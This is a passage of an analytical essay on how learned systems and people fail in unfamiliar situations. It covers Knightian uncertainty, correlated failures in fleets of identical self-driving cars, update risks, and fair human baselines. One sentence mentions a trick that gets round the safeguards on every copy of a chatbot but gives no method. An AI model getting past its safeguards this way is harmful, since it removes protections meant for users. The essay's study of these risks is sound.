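Still, the difference they describe weakens the reply that people also struggle with novelty. If people and machines generalise in different ways, they will often fail in different situations. Lehman and colleagues mention self-driving cars that had trouble with a drifting plastic bag or with traffic lights on the back of a trailer, neither of which would confuse most drivers. A machine and a person might each fail in 10 per cent of new situations, but never in the same ones. So knowing that inexperienced people struggle with some new situations does very little to help an engineer predict which ones the machine will fail in.

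A person and a machine with different weaknesses could in principle cover for each other. If their failures were independent, both would fail in only 1 per cent of these situations. But someone has to recognise which of them is right, and Ilievski and colleagues cite evidence that in many domains such teams do worse than the better member working alone.

### An unfamiliar mushroom

The "Knightian" in Lehman and colleagues' title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, which people can measure with probabilities, from uncertainty, which they can't. Drawing a card from a full pack involves risk. The invention of the wheel was uncertain, because nobody could have given it a probability before anyone had thought of a wheel. Lehman and colleagues argue that machine learning handles risk well but largely ignores these unknown unknowns, because its mathematics usually assumes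 that the world a system is used in will be like the one it was trained in.

In an example from Lehman and colleagues, a machine has learned to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. It then finds a new species whose cap measurements resemble those of edible mushrooms. The machine's network may well classify it as safe to eat, while a sensible forager would leave it alone because it is new. Lehman and colleagues think animals evolved surprise, caution and fear partly to handle such situations.

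A machine that follows ordinary decision theory can also refuse the mushroom. If a meal is worth 1 and death is worth -10,000, eating makes sense only when the chance of poison is below about 1 in 10,000. A machine that is 99 per cent sure the mushroom is edible should therefore leave it. The danger is that a machine could be wrongly 99.999 per cent sure and eat it, and Lehman and colleagues are right that nothing guarantees sensible probabilities far from the training data.

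*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) disputes their claim that probabilities can't cover unknown unknowns. A language model gives some probability to every possible sequence of words, so it can treat the unforeseen as a very rare event. This is correct, but it doesn't help much with the mushroom, because a tiny probability for a sentence about a new species doesn't show whether the species is safe to eat. The probability may also be badly wrong.

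The field may not have a blind spot at all. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes a growing focus on uncertainty that comes from ignorance, including methods that replace a single probability with something less precise. An experiment in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) shows how such a method can work. An agent chooses between two levers. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process picks new probabilities before every turn.

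The agent keeps pulling the second lever because its worst case is better, even if the first has been yielding more. That is reasonable when past results don't help predict future ones. But the researchers had to supply the two levers and the ranges, and a car that encounters a lit firework is given no such options or ranges. The example shows that some researchers do work on the problem, though it covers only uncertainty within limits that someone has set.

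People probably notice unfamiliar situations better than most learned systems do, but their caution is unreliable too, as drivers who enter floodwater show. To measure the difference, researchers would have to give people and machines the same strange cases and let both decline. Neither Lehman and colleagues nor Ilievski and colleagues did this.

### How bad the errors are

Reinforcement learning usually aims for the highest average reward. Lehman and colleagues point out that an average doesn't show how much the results vary. Suppose two taxi firms both take 40 minutes on average to arrive, but the first varies by 5 minutes either way and the second by 20. A passenger who must leave within 50 minutes should choose the first. An aircraft that carries only enough fuel for its planned route saves a little on every normal flight, so a system trained to do well on average may learn to leave spare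 fuel behind, even though that fuel would give the crew more options in an emergency that nobody planned for.

Ilievski and colleagues say that when learned systems fail badly, they have often ignored a crucial difference and made a confident false prediction. In language models this produces "hallucinations", such as invented facts, which the researchers say a human expert can easily catch. People overgeneralise too, for instance by stereotyping. An absurd machine error may do less harm than a plausible human one, because someone is more likely to notice it. That helps only if someone checks the output before the error takes effect, which is possible with a draft report but usually not with a self-driving car on a freeway.

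Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is some evidence in the machines' favor, but the rate covers both familiar and new situations, and many of the cars were empty, so fewer people could be injured.

### A thousand drivers and a thousand copies

Suppose a city has 1,000 drivers on the road when something strange happens, and each has a 10 per cent chance of freezing, independently of the others. Another city has 1,000 driverless cars with identical software. There is a 10 per cent chance that the software can't handle the event and all the cars freeze, and a 90 per cent chance that none do.

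| | 1,000 independent drivers | 1,000 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that freeze | 100 | 100 |
| Typical result | Between about 81 and 119 | 0 or 1,000 |
| Chance that more than 150 freeze | Less than 1 in a million | 10% |
| Chance that all freeze | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10% |
| Chance that none freeze | Practically zero | 90% |

If every frozen car did the same amount of harm, the two cities would be equally badly off on average, and the city with copies would have no trouble nine times out of ten. But a few stopped cars cause delays, while a thousand can shut down a city and block the tow trucks sent to move them. If the harm grows with the square of the number of frozen cars, the city with copies suffers about ten times as much harm on average.

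Real cars fall between these extremes. They share software but see different junctions, so some may freeze while others drive on. For n cars that each have a chance p of freezing, the standard deviation of the number that freeze is

√[ n·p·(1 − p)·(1 + (n − 1)·ρ) ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two cars, from 0 for independent drivers to 1 for perfect copies. With 1,000 cars and p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 9.5 when ρ is 0 and 300 when it is 1. A correlation of only 0.1 already raises it to 95. Even modestly shared weaknesses can therefore produce very bad days, and San Francisco's power cut showed that hundreds of safe individual decisions to ask for help can add up to a traffic jam.

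Lehman and colleagues observe that the usual training set-up can't reveal this danger because it tests one copy at a time. Their other examples are hundreds of cars that all fail in the same rare weather, and a trick that gets round the safeguards on every copy of a chatbot.

Buying from several companies would reduce the correlation but might not remove it. In a preliminary check described in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), researchers gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral 36 questions written to have no determinable answer. All four models replied that the answer couldn't be determined on six questions, and all four gave the same definite answer on five. The researchers used the check to replace unsuitable questions, so some of those five may have had an answer after all. Still, the result suggests that models from different makers can share assumptions.

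People's errors aren't independent either. The same fog or bad advice can mislead thousands of drivers. Lehman and colleagues cite the American mortgage crisis of 2007, before which lenders had assumed that large numbers of risky borrowers would not default together. But people differ in age, training and temperament, so a crowd of drivers usually varies more than a fleet running one program.

### The hot stove and the software update

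Shared software seems to have an advantage over people after a mistake, because a correction can reach every machine that runs it, while a child's lesson stays with that child. But the child learns quickly. Turing noted that a burnt child fears the fire, and Lehman and colleagues similarly describe a child who touches a hot stove once and doesn't do it again. Reinforcement learning can be slow to learn from a single disaster, because the many ordinary examples in the training data outweigh it.

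Suppose each of the 1,000 drivers meets a certain hazard once a year, has a 10 per cent chance of mishandling it, and never repeats the mistake. Together they make about 100 mistakes in the first year, 90 in the second, 81 in the third, and about 650 over ten years. Drivers can learn from each other's accidents through news reports or lessons, but each driver has to hear the warning and remember it.

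If 1,000 copies share a flaw that makes them mishandle the hazard every time, they make nearly three mistakes a day. If the repair takes ten weeks, they make about 190 mistakes before it arrives, more than the people make in their first year. Once the repair reaches every car, the mistakes stop. If the repair takes only a day, the fleet does far better than the people from the start.

This assumes that the repair works. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after an update meant to keep them out. An update can also damage something that worked before. Ilievski and colleagues warn of "catastrophic forgetting", in which further training overwrites earlier skills, and report that the risk seems to be higher for larger language models. Because a bad update can also reach every car, engineers have a reason to send updates to a few cars first, even though this delays the benefit for the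 rest.

### Compared with whom?

So far the comparison has mostly been with an inexperienced person, but hardly anyone would give such a person the job. A city doesn't license taxi drivers who have never driven, for example. Comparing machines with novices is relevant to the general claim that unfamiliarity causes trouble for every kind of learner, but deciding whether to use a particular machine requires comparing it with whoever would otherwise do the work.

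In an example with invented numbers, a program that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina misses 8 cases in 100 when the photographs come from an unfamiliar type of camera. A newly trained assistant would miss 30, and an experienced specialist would miss 4. In a hospital where a specialist examines every photograph, replacing her with the program would double the missed cases. In a village where nobody examines the photographs, the program would find 92 of every 100 cases that now go undetected. The program should therefore replace current practice in the village but not in the hospital, even though it is equally accurate in both.

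For driving, the answer also depends on the comparison. Waymo's crash rate in the insurers' study was about 32 per cent of the average for human drivers. Its cars are therefore safer than professional drivers with excellent records if those professionals crash at half the average rate, but less safe if they crash at a quarter of it. A robotaxi trip might also replace a bus ride or a drive by a tired commuter or a drunk driver, or it might be a trip that nobody would otherwise have made. The crash rate alone can't show which.

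British policy shows how much the wording of a standard matters. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Waymo gears up to launch robotaxis in London this year*, the government wants tests to prove that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe, competent and careful as human drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 refers more narrowly to "careful and competent human drivers", which excludes drunk and reckless ones, so a car could drive better than the average person and still fail that test.

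The defender's best argument for using novices as the standard is that societies let them drive even though they crash more often in their first months, because nobody can become an experienced driver any other way. A fleet's operator could ask for the same allowance, and would need it only once rather than for every new driver. But a learner controls only one car, usually with an experienced person in the next seat. The nearest equivalent for a fleet is a small number of supervised cars. Waymo sent dozens of cars to London with safety drivers to map the city and collect data before offering rides. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) describes Uber and Wayve's new service there starting in a similar way, with a person at the wheel ready to intervene.
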